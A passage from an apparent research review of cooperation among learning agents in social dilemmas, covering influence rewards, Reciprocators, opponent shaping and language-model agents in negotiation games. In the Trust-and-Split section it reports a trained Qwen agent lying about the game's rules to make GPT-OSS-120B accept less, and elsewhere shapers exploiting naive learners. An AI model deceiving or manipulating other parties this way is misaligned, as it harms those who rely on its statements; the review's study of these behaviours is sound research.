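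The influencer thus used its movements to signal whether there were apples. Jaques and colleagues compare this with the waggle dance of bees, and they saw a similar effect in Harvest. The signal saves the other agents wasted journeys, which helps them divide their time between cleaning and harvesting. But in the behaviour they describe, the influencer contributes information and leaves the cleaning to others. This is good evidence that the reward can improve coordination, but not that it makes an agent more willing to do unrewarded work.

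### Influence without cooperation

Jaques and colleagues argue that coordination requires influence. For example, two agents moving an object together must respond to each other. But even if influence is necessary for cooperation, it may not be sufficient. They acknowledge that an agent may be able to influence others in an uncooperative way, and that whether the influence reward leads to cooperation may depend on the task and on how that reward is balanced against the environment's reward.

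The prisoner's dilemma shows how the two can conflict. Player 1 has as much control as possible over a tit-for-tat co-player. If player 1 always cooperates, however, its influence reward is zero, because its behaviour never varies. If it cooperates at random with probability $p$, it averages an ordinary payoff of $-2+p$ and an influence reward of

$$-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.5$, player 1's total reward is highest at $p\approx0.88$. Any positive weight on influence makes the best $p$ less than 1, so a player that would otherwise cooperate in every round has a reason to defect occasionally. The influence reward would also be the same against a co-player that always did the opposite of player 1's last move.

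This conflict is probably weaker in Cleanup and Harvest, because agents there can vary their behaviour harmlessly by moving or standing still. But the influence reward is the same for showing a co-player where an apple is and for blocking its way to the apple, if both change its next action by the same amount. So the ordinary reward has to steer the agent towards helpful influence, but in a social dilemma it often favours defection.

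An influence reward can also lead to behaviour that is neither helpful nor harmful. Jaques and colleagues describe related work by Guckelsberger and colleagues (2018), who designed video-game characters to maximise the influence of their actions on the player's future state. The characters mostly stayed close to the player. The version with a learned model could also lead agents to stay close to others, because it rewards influence only over visible co-players. Jaques and colleagues recognise this, but consider it reasonable because people also seek company.

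### Are messages safer?

Jaques and colleagues argue that influence through messages avoids the problem of uncooperative influence. A listener can ignore a message, and its moves are trained only on ordinary reward. It should therefore learn to respond only to messages that help it earn more reward, so a speaker has to send useful messages to gain influence.

The results give this argument some support. In Cleanup, the message policy worked best with $\alpha=0$, meaning it learned only from the influence reward. Agents with this reward used their symbols more consistently than the control agents, tending to send the same symbol whenever they took the same action. The control agents' messages had almost no relation to what listeners did next. Messages between influence agents were strongly related to the listener's next action, but only at moments of above-average influence. These made up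 less than 10 per cent of all steps, so listeners evidently ignored most messages.

Agents that were influenced more also tended to earn more. Across 100 combinations of settings and random seeds, the correlation between being influenced and individual reward was 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. This is consistent with the messages being useful but doesn't prove it, because settings that helped agents learn well in general could have raised both influence and reward.

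A more basic weakness of the argument is that a message can help the listener without helping the group. A speaker in Harvest could tell a listener where to find the last apples in a patch. The listener would earn more by picking them, but the patch would then stop producing apples, and the speaker would still receive its influence reward.

A listener's willingness to respond doesn't show that the speaker has made it better off. Agents in both games can fine one another, so a speaker could use a symbol as a threat. Obeying may then be the listener's best choice, even though it would have preferred no threat at all. Jaques and colleagues don't report any such threats, but the listener's freedom to ignore messages doesn't rule them out.

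In the paper's experiments, the same agents meet repeatedly, so a speaker that sends false information should lose its influence over time. The paper notes that this protection may not apply when agents meet only once.

### Evidence from other researchers

Other researchers' experiments test the original result only indirectly. A master's thesis from Utrecht University, *Social curiosity in deep multi-agent reinforcement learning*, combined two intrinsic rewards, curiosity and empowerment, in Cleanup and Harvest. It found no conclusive evidence that they significantly changed the outcome. But the agents learned with untuned PPO instead of A3C, and PPO failed in Harvest with or without the intrinsic rewards. The experiment raises doubts about how robust such rewards are, but it isn't a direct failure to replicate the influence result.

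The choice of algorithm also limits what we can learn from the public code. Jaques helped develop an open-source version of the two games to make the research easier to reproduce. According to the documentation in timf34's *Sequential Social Dilemma Games*, a copy of that code, A3C "remains untested", and the only results given are for untuned PPO.

Fayad and Ibrahim (2021), in *Influence-Based Reinforcement Learning for Intrinsically-Motivated Agents*, compared the influence reward with their own method on two tasks. In the first, two agents had to push a heavy box in the same direction at the same time. In the second, both had to reach the same room by opening doors for each other. Over ten runs, agents with the influence reward averaged a score of 87 in the first task, compared with 147 for the new method, and their scores varied much more between runs. In the second task, they succeeded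 25 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for the new method. Neither task is a social dilemma, so these results concern coordination, which the influence reward should be best at.

Fayad and Ibrahim measure an agent's influence by how much its behaviour helps its teammates get closer to their target returns. The later *PIMAEX* (Kölle, Tochtermann and colleagues, 2025) encourages exploration by having agents reward peers for influencing them to discover unfamiliar states. Neither method was designed to deal with an agent that gains by defecting.

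### Rewarding an answer in kind

In *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024) object that KL divergence measures how much a co-player's behaviour changes but not whether the change benefits anyone. They instead measure influence on returns, and reward an agent for reciprocating both help and harm.

*Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2019) had already shown that this kind of reciprocity can work in Cleanup. Some of its agents, called imitators, matched how prosocially a co-player behaved. One type used a measure of prosocial behaviour that the designer supplied, while the other learned during play which actions were prosocial. Both types led their co-player to contribute far more to the public good than selfish agents did.

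Zhou and colleagues' agents, which they call Reciprocators, start by measuring how much each action helped or harmed the other player. Player 2's value influence on player 1 is

$$v^{2\to1}_t=Q^1(s_t,a^1_t,a^2_t)-\sum_b\pi^2(b\mid s_t)\,Q^1(s_t,a^1_t,b)$$

This is the same comparison as in the numerator of Kong and colleagues' sharing rule. Player 1 also calculates its own influence on player 2, $v^{1\to2}_t$, and keeps a running balance of the difference:

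$$B_t=B_{t-1}+v^{2\to1}_t-v^{1\to2}_t$$

A positive balance means that player 2 has helped player 1 more than player 1 has helped player 2. Player 1 then receives the reciprocal reward

$$r^{\text{rec}}_t=B_{t-1}\,v^{1\to2}_t$$

This term is positive if player 1 helps when the balance is positive or harms when it is negative. The designer adds the term to player 1's ordinary reward with a fixed weight, which was 5 in the prisoner's dilemma.

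As an example, suppose both players have been choosing at random and we count only payoffs from the current round. Cooperating is then worth +1 to the other player and defecting is worth −1. Starting from a balance of zero, one round has these effects on player 1:

| First round | New balance | Reciprocal reward for cooperating next | For defecting next |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CD | −2 | −2 | +2 |
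| DC | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| DD | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Player 1 now has a reason to retaliate after being exploited and to make amends after exploiting player 2. If both cooperate while player 1 is in debt, their favours cancel out, so the balance stays at +2 and player 1 keeps being rewarded for cooperating. But this can also prolong mutual defection, because if both defect while the balance is −2, it stays there until player 2 cooperates while player 1 defects.

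When the balance is zero, player 1 has only its ordinary reward to guide it. The rule therefore differs from tit-for-tat, which always cooperates after mutual cooperation.

### Why this is also a form of shaping

The reciprocal reward is designed to change what player 2 learns between episodes by changing how player 1 behaves within them. If player 1 reciprocates strongly enough, player 2's ordinary gradient updates move it towards cooperation, as they do against a tit-for-tat player.

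A Reciprocator never calculates this effect. Unlike LOLA, M-FOS and LOQA, it needs neither a special gradient nor repeated practice against new learners, because its reward has a built-in incentive to reciprocate. It is a shaping method because of its reward's effect on a learning co-player, although the agent considers only the current episode.

Zhou and colleagues matched Reciprocators against several other learners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma with exact gradients. The table gives the average returns for each learner against a naive learner and against M-FOS, listing its own return before its opponent's.

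| Learner | Against a naive learner | Against M-FOS |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −1.98, −1.98 | −1.88, −0.65 |
| LOLA | −1.30, −1.52 | −1.02, −1.02 |
| M-FOS | −0.65, −1.88 | −1.01, −1.01 |
| Reciprocator | −1.03, −1.06 | −1.06, −0.98 |

The Reciprocator led the naive learner to cooperate and split the gains almost equally, whereas M-FOS took most of the gains. M-FOS could exploit the Reciprocator only slightly. When two Reciprocators played each other, each scored −1.06.

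These returns exclude the reciprocal reward, so they also show whether an owner would benefit from choosing a Reciprocator. Switching from a naive learner to a Reciprocator raised the owner's return against every type of learner in the comparison except another Reciprocator, where the return stayed the same. But an owner able to train M-FOS would do better to choose it, because it got a higher return than the Reciprocator against every type of co-player. The difference was only 0.03 against LOLA, but 0.38 against a naive learner.

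When the agents had to learn from sampled play, the Reciprocator still shaped a naive learner, but its own rate of cooperation kept rising and falling. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to how value influence is calculated. Once the naive learner cooperates predictably, each act of cooperation is no better than expected, so its measured influence falls almost to zero. The ordinary reward then dominates, and the Reciprocator begins to defect. The naive learner responds by defecting more often too, which makes its cooperation less predictable and restores the reciprocal reward. Kong and colleagues' rule has a similar weakness.

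If a Reciprocator updated its expectations after every episode using only the latest play, a co-player could defect consistently until the Reciprocator no longer counted its defection as harm. Zhou and colleagues reduce this risk by estimating the expectations from several past episodes and updating them only periodically.

### Results in the Coin Game

Zhou and colleagues also ran the Coin Game with eight random seeds. A naive learner facing a Reciprocator came to collect a larger share of coins of its own colour than one facing M-FOS, and both the learner and the Reciprocator ended with positive rewards. Both also collected coins at close to the best possible rate, so the Reciprocator changed which coins the learner preferred without preventing it from collecting them. M-FOS got its high score in the same experiments by reaching coins before the naive learner could.

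Two Reciprocators averaged a reward of about 8 each over 32 steps. Zhou and colleagues compare this with about 2 for LOLA agents that had to infer each other's policies, a figure taken from separate experiments by Foerster and colleagues. But if both agents have a reciprocal reward, the designer may have replaced the social dilemma with an easier game. Zhou and colleagues reply that the reward encourages shaping and doesn't favour cooperation for its own sake. The results with naive learners are better evidence for this, because the naive learner's rewards were unchanged.

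Zhou and colleagues never tested the method with more than two players or in Cleanup and Harvest, the games used to test the original influence reward. They also chose the weight of the reciprocal reward by hand. If it is too low, the agent may not reciprocate strongly enough to teach its co-player anything, and if it is too high, the agent may sacrifice too much of its ordinary reward.

Measuring influence on returns also requires more information. Jaques and colleagues' agents need to know only what the others did, while Reciprocators see the full state of the game, every player's actions and every player's rewards. An influence reward can't distinguish help from harm unless the agent observes its co-player's rewards. In *Fairness over Equality*, Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) consider the need for access to other agents' rewards or actions a significant limitation of many remedies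 for social dilemmas.

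## Do language-model agents show the same failures and respond to the same remedies?

The learners described so far began with random policies and no knowledge of people. A language model has already learned to predict an enormous amount of human writing, and its developers have then trained it to be helpful, a stage called post-training. It may therefore start with a habit of reciprocating, which two random learners lack. If that habit is strong enough, each model's gradient would point towards cooperation from the beginning, but ordinary training could gradually remove a habit that is too weak.

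### The habits models start with

Early tests gave some grounds for optimism. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises experiments in which Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5, all released by 2024, played the prisoner's dilemma against opponents that defected at different rates. All three cooperated at least as much as a typical human player, and Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were especially forgiving when the opponent rarely defected. Llama 3 was harsher and exploited its opponent unless the opponent always cooperated. GPT-4 never cooperated again after a single defection.

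Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, often defect simply because they consider only one round. In *SODE* (2026), their written steps show them calculating the expected payoff of a single round, although the game was repeated. They ended up near mutual defection against an extortionate opponent, but a model that considers only one round isn't refusing extortion in the hope of a better offer. Models without this reasoning stage adapted little, and Llama even tended to cooperate more with an extortioner than with a generous opponent.

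### Three games for language models

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, tested what happens to these habits when models train on their own rewards. Pairs of agents played ten rounds of one of three games.

The first game was the prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs $T = 5$, $R = 3$, $P = 1$ and $S = 0$. The models' training data probably included descriptions of this game, so the researchers left out its name and called the moves A and B.

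The second, Split No-Comm, is a text version of the negotiation game from the original Advantage Alignment experiments. The items are now hats, books and balls, each worth 1 or 10 to each agent. When claims overlap, the agents again split the items in proportion to what each asked for.

Piche and colleagues designed the third game, Trust-and-Split, to make communication necessary. The agents divide ten coins. Each is privately dealt rock, paper or scissors, and the agent with the winning hand values each coin at 10, while the other values each at 1. Each agent sends one message before they make their proposals. Both hands and proposals become public before the next round, so an agent can lie, but its partner will find out and can retaliate.

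Suppose both agents tell the truth about their hands. A cooperator asks for all the coins when it has the winning hand and none otherwise, and a defector always asks for all of them. Averaged over both hands, the payoffs per round are:

| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 50, 50 | 25, 52.5 |
| Defect | 52.5, 25 | 27.5, 27.5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma with very little temptation to defect. Defecting raises an agent's payoff by 2.5 and lowers its partner's by 25. By the same reasoning as before, cooperating gives an agent a higher payoff once its partner's reciprocity exceeds about 0.1, compared with 0.52 in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, so even a weak tendency to reciprocate should be enough.

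### Ordinary training makes the models greedy

Piche and colleagues trained open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters, against copies of themselves. They used a multi-agent version of GRPO, a common method for training language models that reinforces outputs that earn more than the average of a group of samples. Each agent learned only from its own reward.

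Every model ended up playing greedily in every game. In the prisoner's dilemma, all the models' rewards started above the level of mutual defection and gradually fell. In the two negotiation games, the Qwen models briefly did better than greedy play before becoming greedy, while the Llama and Gemma models started badly and moved directly to greedy play. Agents in Split No-Comm learned to claim the maximum of every item, including those they valued less than their partner did. In Trust-and-Split, agents kept telling the truth about their hands but asked for all the coins. They had learned to communicate well enough to cooperate, so poor communication doesn't explain the result.

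Greedy training can also produce agents that take advantage of a much larger model. Piche and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model against OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, which they kept frozen and set to low reasoning effort. The Qwen agent did poorly at first, but after about 50 training steps it began to earn more than its opponent, and the gap then widened.

One of its tricks was to misstate the rules. When it held scissors against rock, it would claim that scissors beat rock, that it therefore valued the coins more, and that GPT-OSS-120B should ask for less. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. In the example that Piche and colleagues examined, its reasoning dealt with arithmetic and didn't consider whether the other agent was deceiving it. GPT-5 nano, a small commercial model, accepted the same kind of claim, though in an experiment that was run only once. Both models used low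 reasoning effort and neither could learn from being cheated, so the results are weak evidence of how a more careful opponent would fare.

### Running Advantage Alignment on a language model

LOLA is impractical for language-model agents because the computation it requires grows with the square of the number of parameters. Advantage Alignment, which multiplies the agent's past advantages by its co-player's current one, needs only an ordinary policy gradient. But it also needs good estimates of both agents' advantages, which are hard to get from a long conversation.

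GRPO normally gets its estimates by sampling several answers to the same prompt. In a game with many turns, each prompt contains everything the agents have written so far, so sampling several continuations at every turn would be too expensive. Piche and colleagues instead played $K$ complete games from the same random seed, which gave the agents the same hands or item values in each game. If $G^i_{t,k}$ is agent $i$'s return from round $t$ onwards in game $k$, its advantage is approximately

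$$A^i_{t,k}\approx G^i_{t,k}-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{m\ne k}G^i_{t,m}$$

Suppose an agent earns 340 from round 3 onwards in one game, and 300, 280 and 320 in three others with the same seed. The other three average 300, so its advantage in round 3 of the first game is +40. All four games deal the same hands, so luck with the hands doesn't distort the comparison. Every token, or piece of text, that the agent wrote in that round gets the same credit.

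The second change was a buffer of past agents. In half of its training games, the agent faced an earlier version of itself from this buffer. Storing many complete language models would take a lot of memory, so the researchers trained only LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters added to a model whose own parameters stay fixed. The buffer then stored only an adapter for each past agent.

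To see which parts mattered, Piche and colleagues removed them one at a time and trained each version three times. These are the average rewards per round when the agents played each other:

| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| No buffer of past agents | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| No shared-seed baseline | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
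| No Advantage Alignment term | 1.00 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

Greedy play earns 1, 82.5 and 27.5 in the three games. The Advantage Alignment term was therefore essential in all of them, while each of the other changes prevented failure in one game. The term's weight, $\beta$, also had to be set carefully. When it was too high, agents could increase the term by making their own advantages negative, since the product of two negative numbers is positive.

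### Payoffs against friendly, greedy and learning opponents

The main experiments used the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, with eight training runs per game. The table gives the average reward per round for each agent in a pair. Cooperators and greedy agents followed fixed rules in Split No-Comm. In Trust-and-Split, the researchers trained the cooperators on the sum of both agents' rewards and the greedy agents on their own rewards.

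| Pair | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy, greedy | 82.5, 82.5 | 27.5, 27.5 |
| Cooperator, greedy | 68.3, 141.7 | 17.5, 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment, same | 109.8, 109.8 | 41.6, 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment, cooperator | 134.0, 102.7 | 44.9, 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment, greedy | 82.0, 86.5 | 26.2, 30.0 |

Piche and colleagues report that the trained pairs reached about 86 per cent of the best possible total in Split No-Comm, but greedy agents already get about 65 per cent. In both negotiation games, the trained pairs achieved roughly 60 per cent of the possible improvement over greedy play. These figures are averages over eight runs. In each game, two runs ended in greedy play, and the other six did considerably better than the average, earning about 46 out of a possible 50 in Trust-and-Split.

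Resistance to exploitation was more consistent. Greedy opponents gained only a little from the trained agents, partly because these agents begin by cooperating. In one Trust-and-Split game, an agent punished a greedy proposal and cooperated again once its partner did. The agents also exploited unconditional cooperators, as expected of agents trained for their own reward.

The most informative test trained a new agent to maximise its own reward against a frozen Advantage Alignment agent. GPT-OSS-120B had failed the same test. Over eight runs, the new agent could not exploit its opponent and learned to cooperate. Earlier tests of Advantage Alignment had used only fixed opponents, so this is the first direct evidence among the experiments described here that its policies can lead a naive learner to cooperate.

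The method may not transfer easily to other models. When Piche and colleagues applied the same settings, without retuning, to Olmo 3, another 7-billion-parameter model, all three runs broke down and the agent began to produce malformed text. The agents' language also gradually deteriorated in the failed Qwen runs. Training still uses both agents' rewards, which rival developers would have to share, and all three games have only two players.

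### Shaping with a summary in the prompt

Advantage Alignment aims at reciprocity, but an agent that plans over a co-player's whole course of learning could aim for more, as M-FOS and Shaper did. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, by Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, introduced ShapeLLM, a method of this kind for language models.

Shaper keeps its memory of earlier episodes in a recurrent network, which most language models don't have, so ShapeLLM writes the memory into the prompt. Before each move, the agent reads what both players did in the previous round and a running count of every outcome so far, such as "CC: 1, CD: 1, DC: 2, DD: 3". The count carries over between episodes, so it shows whether the co-player's behaviour is changing. The co-player learns after each 20-round episode, and the shaper only after five episodes. Weis and colleagues also had agents adapt to co-players through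 memory, but they used small sequence models that weren't trained on human language.

Garcia Segura and colleagues used a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters for both players. After training, each pair played 100 games. Their ordinary prisoner's dilemma had payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper, naive learner |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00, 1.00 | 3.96, 0.10 |
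| Matching pennies | −0.03, 0.03 | 0.99, −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.98, 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30, 1.30 | 3.96, 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a bonus for the shaper | 1.00, 1.00 | 5.88, 2.86 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper defected while the naive learner cooperated in more than 95 per cent of rounds. The pair's combined reward doubled even though the naive learner lost nine tenths of its own reward. During training, the shaper first reduced its cooperation, then held it steady for a while to keep the naive learner cooperating, and finally reduced it further.

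A naive learner facing constant defection would earn more by defecting. The 0.10 therefore probably comes from a learner that hadn't yet adapted, and it might have recovered with more training and exploration. The result still shows that one language model can lead another into a policy that is very bad for it. In a control experiment, a naive learner that was given a count of outcomes within each episode still ended in mutual defection, so the extra information alone doesn't explain the shaper's success.

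Shaping raised both players' rewards in the last two games. In the stag hunt, nine out of ten pairs of naive learners settled for foraging, while every pair with a shaper learned to hunt together. The shaper's reward did not need to change because joint hunting was already its best outcome.

The cooperative prisoner's dilemma did need such a change. The researchers raised the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6, so it no longer gained by exploiting a cooperator, and shaping then benefited both players. They also considered giving the shaper the sum of both players' rewards, but found that this favoured an outcome in which the shaper cooperated and its co-player defected, because such a shaper, like the prosocial learners described earlier, gains by cooperating even with a defector. With the raised payoff, the shaper still does better by defecting against a defector, which keeps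 its cooperation conditional.

These experiments are small. Each move was a single token, so the agents couldn't persuade or threaten each other, and Garcia Segura and colleagues tested only one model.

### What instructions and messages can do

Language models can follow written instructions, so the simplest remedy is to tell them how to play. Piche and colleagues instructed untrained models to play tit-for-tat and explained what cooperating and defecting meant in each game. This worked in the prisoner's dilemma, where copying the other player's last move is easy. It didn't produce robust cooperation in the negotiation games, where an agent has to judge whether a proposal was fair.

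Telling agents how to cooperate may not be enough, even when they lose nothing by helping. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) tested agents that needed information from one another and neither gained nor lost money by sharing it. Most models still fell short of perfect play when the researchers told them exactly when to ask, share and submit their work. The researchers also offered a bonus of $1,000, a tenth of a task's value, for each piece of information shared. This showed which of these models had been able to share but hadn't. Two smaller models improved when they could no longer see other agents' earnings, which suggests that they had been treating the task as a contest.

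Letting agents talk helps most when they already want the same outcome. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had four different models play a stag hunt. The models never hunted together without messages, but cooperation rose to 96.7 per cent when each could send a single word beforehand.

The same one-word messages had a mixed effect in a public goods game with punishment. When the game multiplied contributions by 1.6, messages raised the contribution rate from 48 to 71 per cent but lowered the average payoff from 184 to 128. Madmoun and Lahlou explain that agents who signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment. With a multiplier of 4, everyone contributed and payoffs rose slightly.

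They also tried teaching the agents by having them play a series of simpler games first, with another language model writing lessons from each game into their prompts. Payoffs in the final game were 27.4 per cent lower than for agents without this preparation. Several of the early games were very short prisoner's dilemmas that taught agents to expect defection, and they carried that lesson into a longer game where cooperation could have raised their payoffs. When bland lessons replaced the strategic ones, payoffs were higher than with no preparation. So advice in a prompt can change behaviour a great deal, including by making agents give up on cooperation too early.

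### Changing the rules instead of the agents

Prompting and training are both attempts to change the agent. An alternative is to keep the agents self-interested and change the game. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of doing this in four social dilemmas: the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game, and the traveller's dilemma, in which players gain by slightly undercutting each other's price.

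They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, all without further training. They told each agent to maximise its own points. In a single round with no mechanism, nearly every model defected almost all the time, including those that didn't reason first. The exception was GPT-4o, the oldest, which cooperated about half the time in most of the games. How much earlier models cooperated is therefore a poor guide to how much newer ones will.

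With the repetition mechanism, the same agents keep meeting. With reputation, agents change partners each round but can see a partner's recent record and, in one version, the records of that partner's past partners. A mediator is a program that plays for any agent that delegates to it, following a published plan such as cooperating only if everyone delegates. Contracts work much as in Christoffersen and colleagues' experiments, except that the agents write the terms themselves. The agents also design the mediators and vote on which proposals to use.

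The scores below combine all four games, where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. The last column is for a simulated population in which models that earn more become more common.

| Mechanism | Equal mix of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Reputation, including past partners' records | 0.23 | not calculated |
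| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that full cooperation can be an equilibrium under repetition, mediation, contracts and the fuller version of reputation. Where the game is repeated, this requires a high enough chance that it will continue. The large differences in the first column must therefore come from how well the models use each mechanism. Giving the models more information about their partners' pasts made reputation less effective. Contracts did well partly because a group needs only one good proposal, after which the remaining decision is easy.

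Selection improved the scores by removing models that handled a mechanism badly, while no individual model learned anything. The result is still encouraging, because the same selection removed the cooperators when there was no mechanism.

Payoffs were again uneven despite the high total. Under contracts, the two versions of Gemini averaged 1.06 and 1.14, more than they would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude averaged 0.56 and GPT-4o 0.45. The experiment also assumes enforceable contracts and an honest mediator.

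### Hundreds of agents

All of these groups were small. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied larger ones by having models write their strategies as computer code in advance. Running a program takes much less computation than asking a language model for every move, and a developer can inspect the code before using it. For each game, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote 512 strategies under "collective" instructions, such as an instruction to be altruistic, and 512 under "selfish" ones.

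The strategies then played 20 rounds in groups of up to 256. The first game was a public goods game. In the second, everyone received a benefit if at least half the group contributed. In the third, agents harvested a shared resource that could run out. Each agent saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round, so it couldn't single out a defector.

The instructions clearly mattered, but their effect depended on the model and on the rest of the group. In the public goods game, the total reward of the Claude and GPT groups collapsed when only about 40 per cent of the strategies were collective, while the Gemini groups did well even when every strategy was selfish. But in the shared-resource game, a group of 64 Gemini strategies, all written under collective instructions, achieved only half of the possible welfare.

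Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and instructions of users who earned more. The table shows welfare on a scale from the worst possible total to the best. The share of users who still gave collective instructions is in brackets.

| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% (40%) | 4% (11%) |
| Contribution threshold | 57% (18%) | 23% (9%) |
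| Shared resource | 91% (56%) | 15% (19%) |

Part of the decline comes from the games themselves. In the public goods game, each contribution is doubled and then divided equally among the group. A contributor gets back half its contribution in a group of four, but only about 3 per cent in a group of 64, so members of large groups have a much stronger incentive not to contribute. Small groups are also more likely to consist entirely of cooperators by chance, and other users then copy these successful cooperators.

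In Tewolde and colleagues' experiments, repeated play between pairs of agents still supported cooperation under selection, but these large groups also played repeatedly and did badly. An agent with a single partner can punish a defector by defecting, but in an anonymous group of 64, defecting hurts everyone, including the agents that cooperated.

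## How do the methods fare with more players and less information?

The difficulty of punishing a single defector in a group also affects opponent shaping, which researchers developed mostly in two-player games. Souly, Willi and colleagues (2023), in *Leading the Pack*, extended Shaper, which learns from whole courses of its co-players' learning, to games with three to five players. They compared it with LOLA and naive learners over five runs in each of these games:

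| Game | Effect of cooperating | Cooperators needed |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Costs 1 and gives each co-player 2 | Each one adds to the total |
| Snowdrift | Clears the road for everyone; those who shovel share the cost | One |
| Tragedy of the commons | Costs 3; everyone gets 5 if enough players cooperate | 2 of 3, 3 of 4 or 3 of 5 |
| Stag hunt | Costs 3 and adds 6 to a catch that everyone shares | About half the group or more |

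A single shaping agent among naive learners generally raised the total reward, and Shaper did better than LOLA in most games. But the advantage shrank as Souly and colleagues added players, until neither method did better than naive learning. In every three-player game, Shaper earned more than its co-players. In larger groups it sometimes couldn't exploit them, and in some of those cases it accepted a lower reward to avoid an outcome that was bad for the group.

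Adding more shapers helped only in some games. In snowdrift it raised the total payoff, because only one player has to shovel and the shapers could more easily leave that to a naive learner. In the prisoner's dilemma the total payoff was highest when about a third of the players were shapers, and it fell when they became the majority and over-exploited the remaining learners. In the two games that need many cooperators, two shapers coordinated in a group of three, with one cooperating and the other defecting. In larger groups the shapers failed to coordinate, even though those in each group had evolved together and so were used to one another.

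### Why one agent's leverage shrinks

Souly and colleagues don't derive the decline, but their prisoner's dilemma suggests a cause. A shaper makes one move per round, and all its co-players feel the effect. Suppose it cooperates only if every co-player cooperated in the previous round. A learner that cooperates loses 1, and it gets 2 back only if all the other learners cooperated too. If each of them does so with probability $q$ in a game of $n$ players, the slope of the learner's payoff in its own probability of cooperating is, without discounting,

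$$2q^{\,n-2}-1$$

| Players | Slope at $q=0.5$ | Learners move towards cooperation if |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +1 | always |
| 3 | 0 | $q$ is above 0.50 |
| 4 | −0.50 | $q$ is above 0.71 |
| 5 | −0.75 | $q$ is above 0.79 |

With four or five players, learners that start at random therefore drift towards defection even though the shaper reciprocates as strictly as it can. A more lenient shaper, which cooperates in proportion to the number of cooperators, does no better because each learner controls only $1/(n-1)$ of the shaper's response. The slope is then $2/(n-1)-1$, which is also negative with more than three players.

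If the shaper can tell its co-players apart, it can respond to one learner and ignore the rest. That restores the slope of +1 for the chosen learner, but the others still have no reason to cooperate. At most two of the $n$ players then cooperate, so as $n$ grows, the shaper's effect on the group's total shrinks relative to what full cooperation would achieve.

Threshold games add a difficulty, because a player gains from cooperating only when its choice brings the group to the threshold. In the five-player commons, this requires exactly two of a learner's four co-players to cooperate, which happens 37.5 per cent of the time if everyone moves at random. The expected gain from cooperating is then about 1.9, less than the 3 the learner gives up. A shaper has to move several learners together before any of them benefits. Difficulty also depends on more than group size. Souly and colleagues point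 out that random players reach the threshold 50 per cent of the time in the five-player game but only 31 per cent in the four-player one, so the smaller game is harder.

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, derive a group-size limit for Q-learners that don't try to shape other players. In their public goods game, $k$ players share contributions that are multiplied by $r_A$ while the environment is healthy and by a smaller $r_B$ once it has degraded. The chance of degradation equals the fraction of defectors, and the environment recovers only if everyone cooperates.

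If a single player defects in the healthy state, it saves $1-r_A/k$ of its contribution. With probability $1/k$ it also causes a bad round, which costs it $r_A-r_B$. Cooperation in both states is stable only if the expected loss is larger, which means

$$k<r_A+\gamma(r_A-r_B)$$

The condition also requires $\gamma(r_A-r_B)$ to be at least 1. With $r_A=3$, $r_B=1.5$ and $\gamma=0.96$, groups of four can sustain cooperation but groups of five can't.

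### How much practice does shaping take?

M-FOS and Shaper learn by trial and error, and adding players gives them more situations to try. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (Fung, Wan and colleagues, 2024) bounds the amount of practice needed by R-FOS, a simplified M-FOS that keeps its estimates in a table and rounds continuous policies to a grid. R-FOS sets its reward estimate to the maximum for anything it has seldom tried, which makes it explore.

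The bound limits the number of steps in the meta-game at which the agent's policy is worse than the best possible one by more than a chosen tolerance $\varepsilon$, plus an error from the rounding. When the agent sees the last $h$ steps of play, that number is, with high probability, at most of the order of

$$m^{2nh}\left(1+\frac{2\sqrt{m}}{\lambda}\right)^{m}\cdot\frac{1}{\varepsilon^3(1-\gamma)^6}$$

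Here $m$ is the number of states in the ordinary game times the number of actions, $n$ is the number of agents and $\lambda$ is the spacing of the grid. The bound grows exponentially with the number of agents. Matching pennies has one state and two actions, so with two agents each extra step of history multiplies the bound by $2^4=16$. With three agents the factor would be 64, so four steps of history would increase the bound 256 times more than with two agents.

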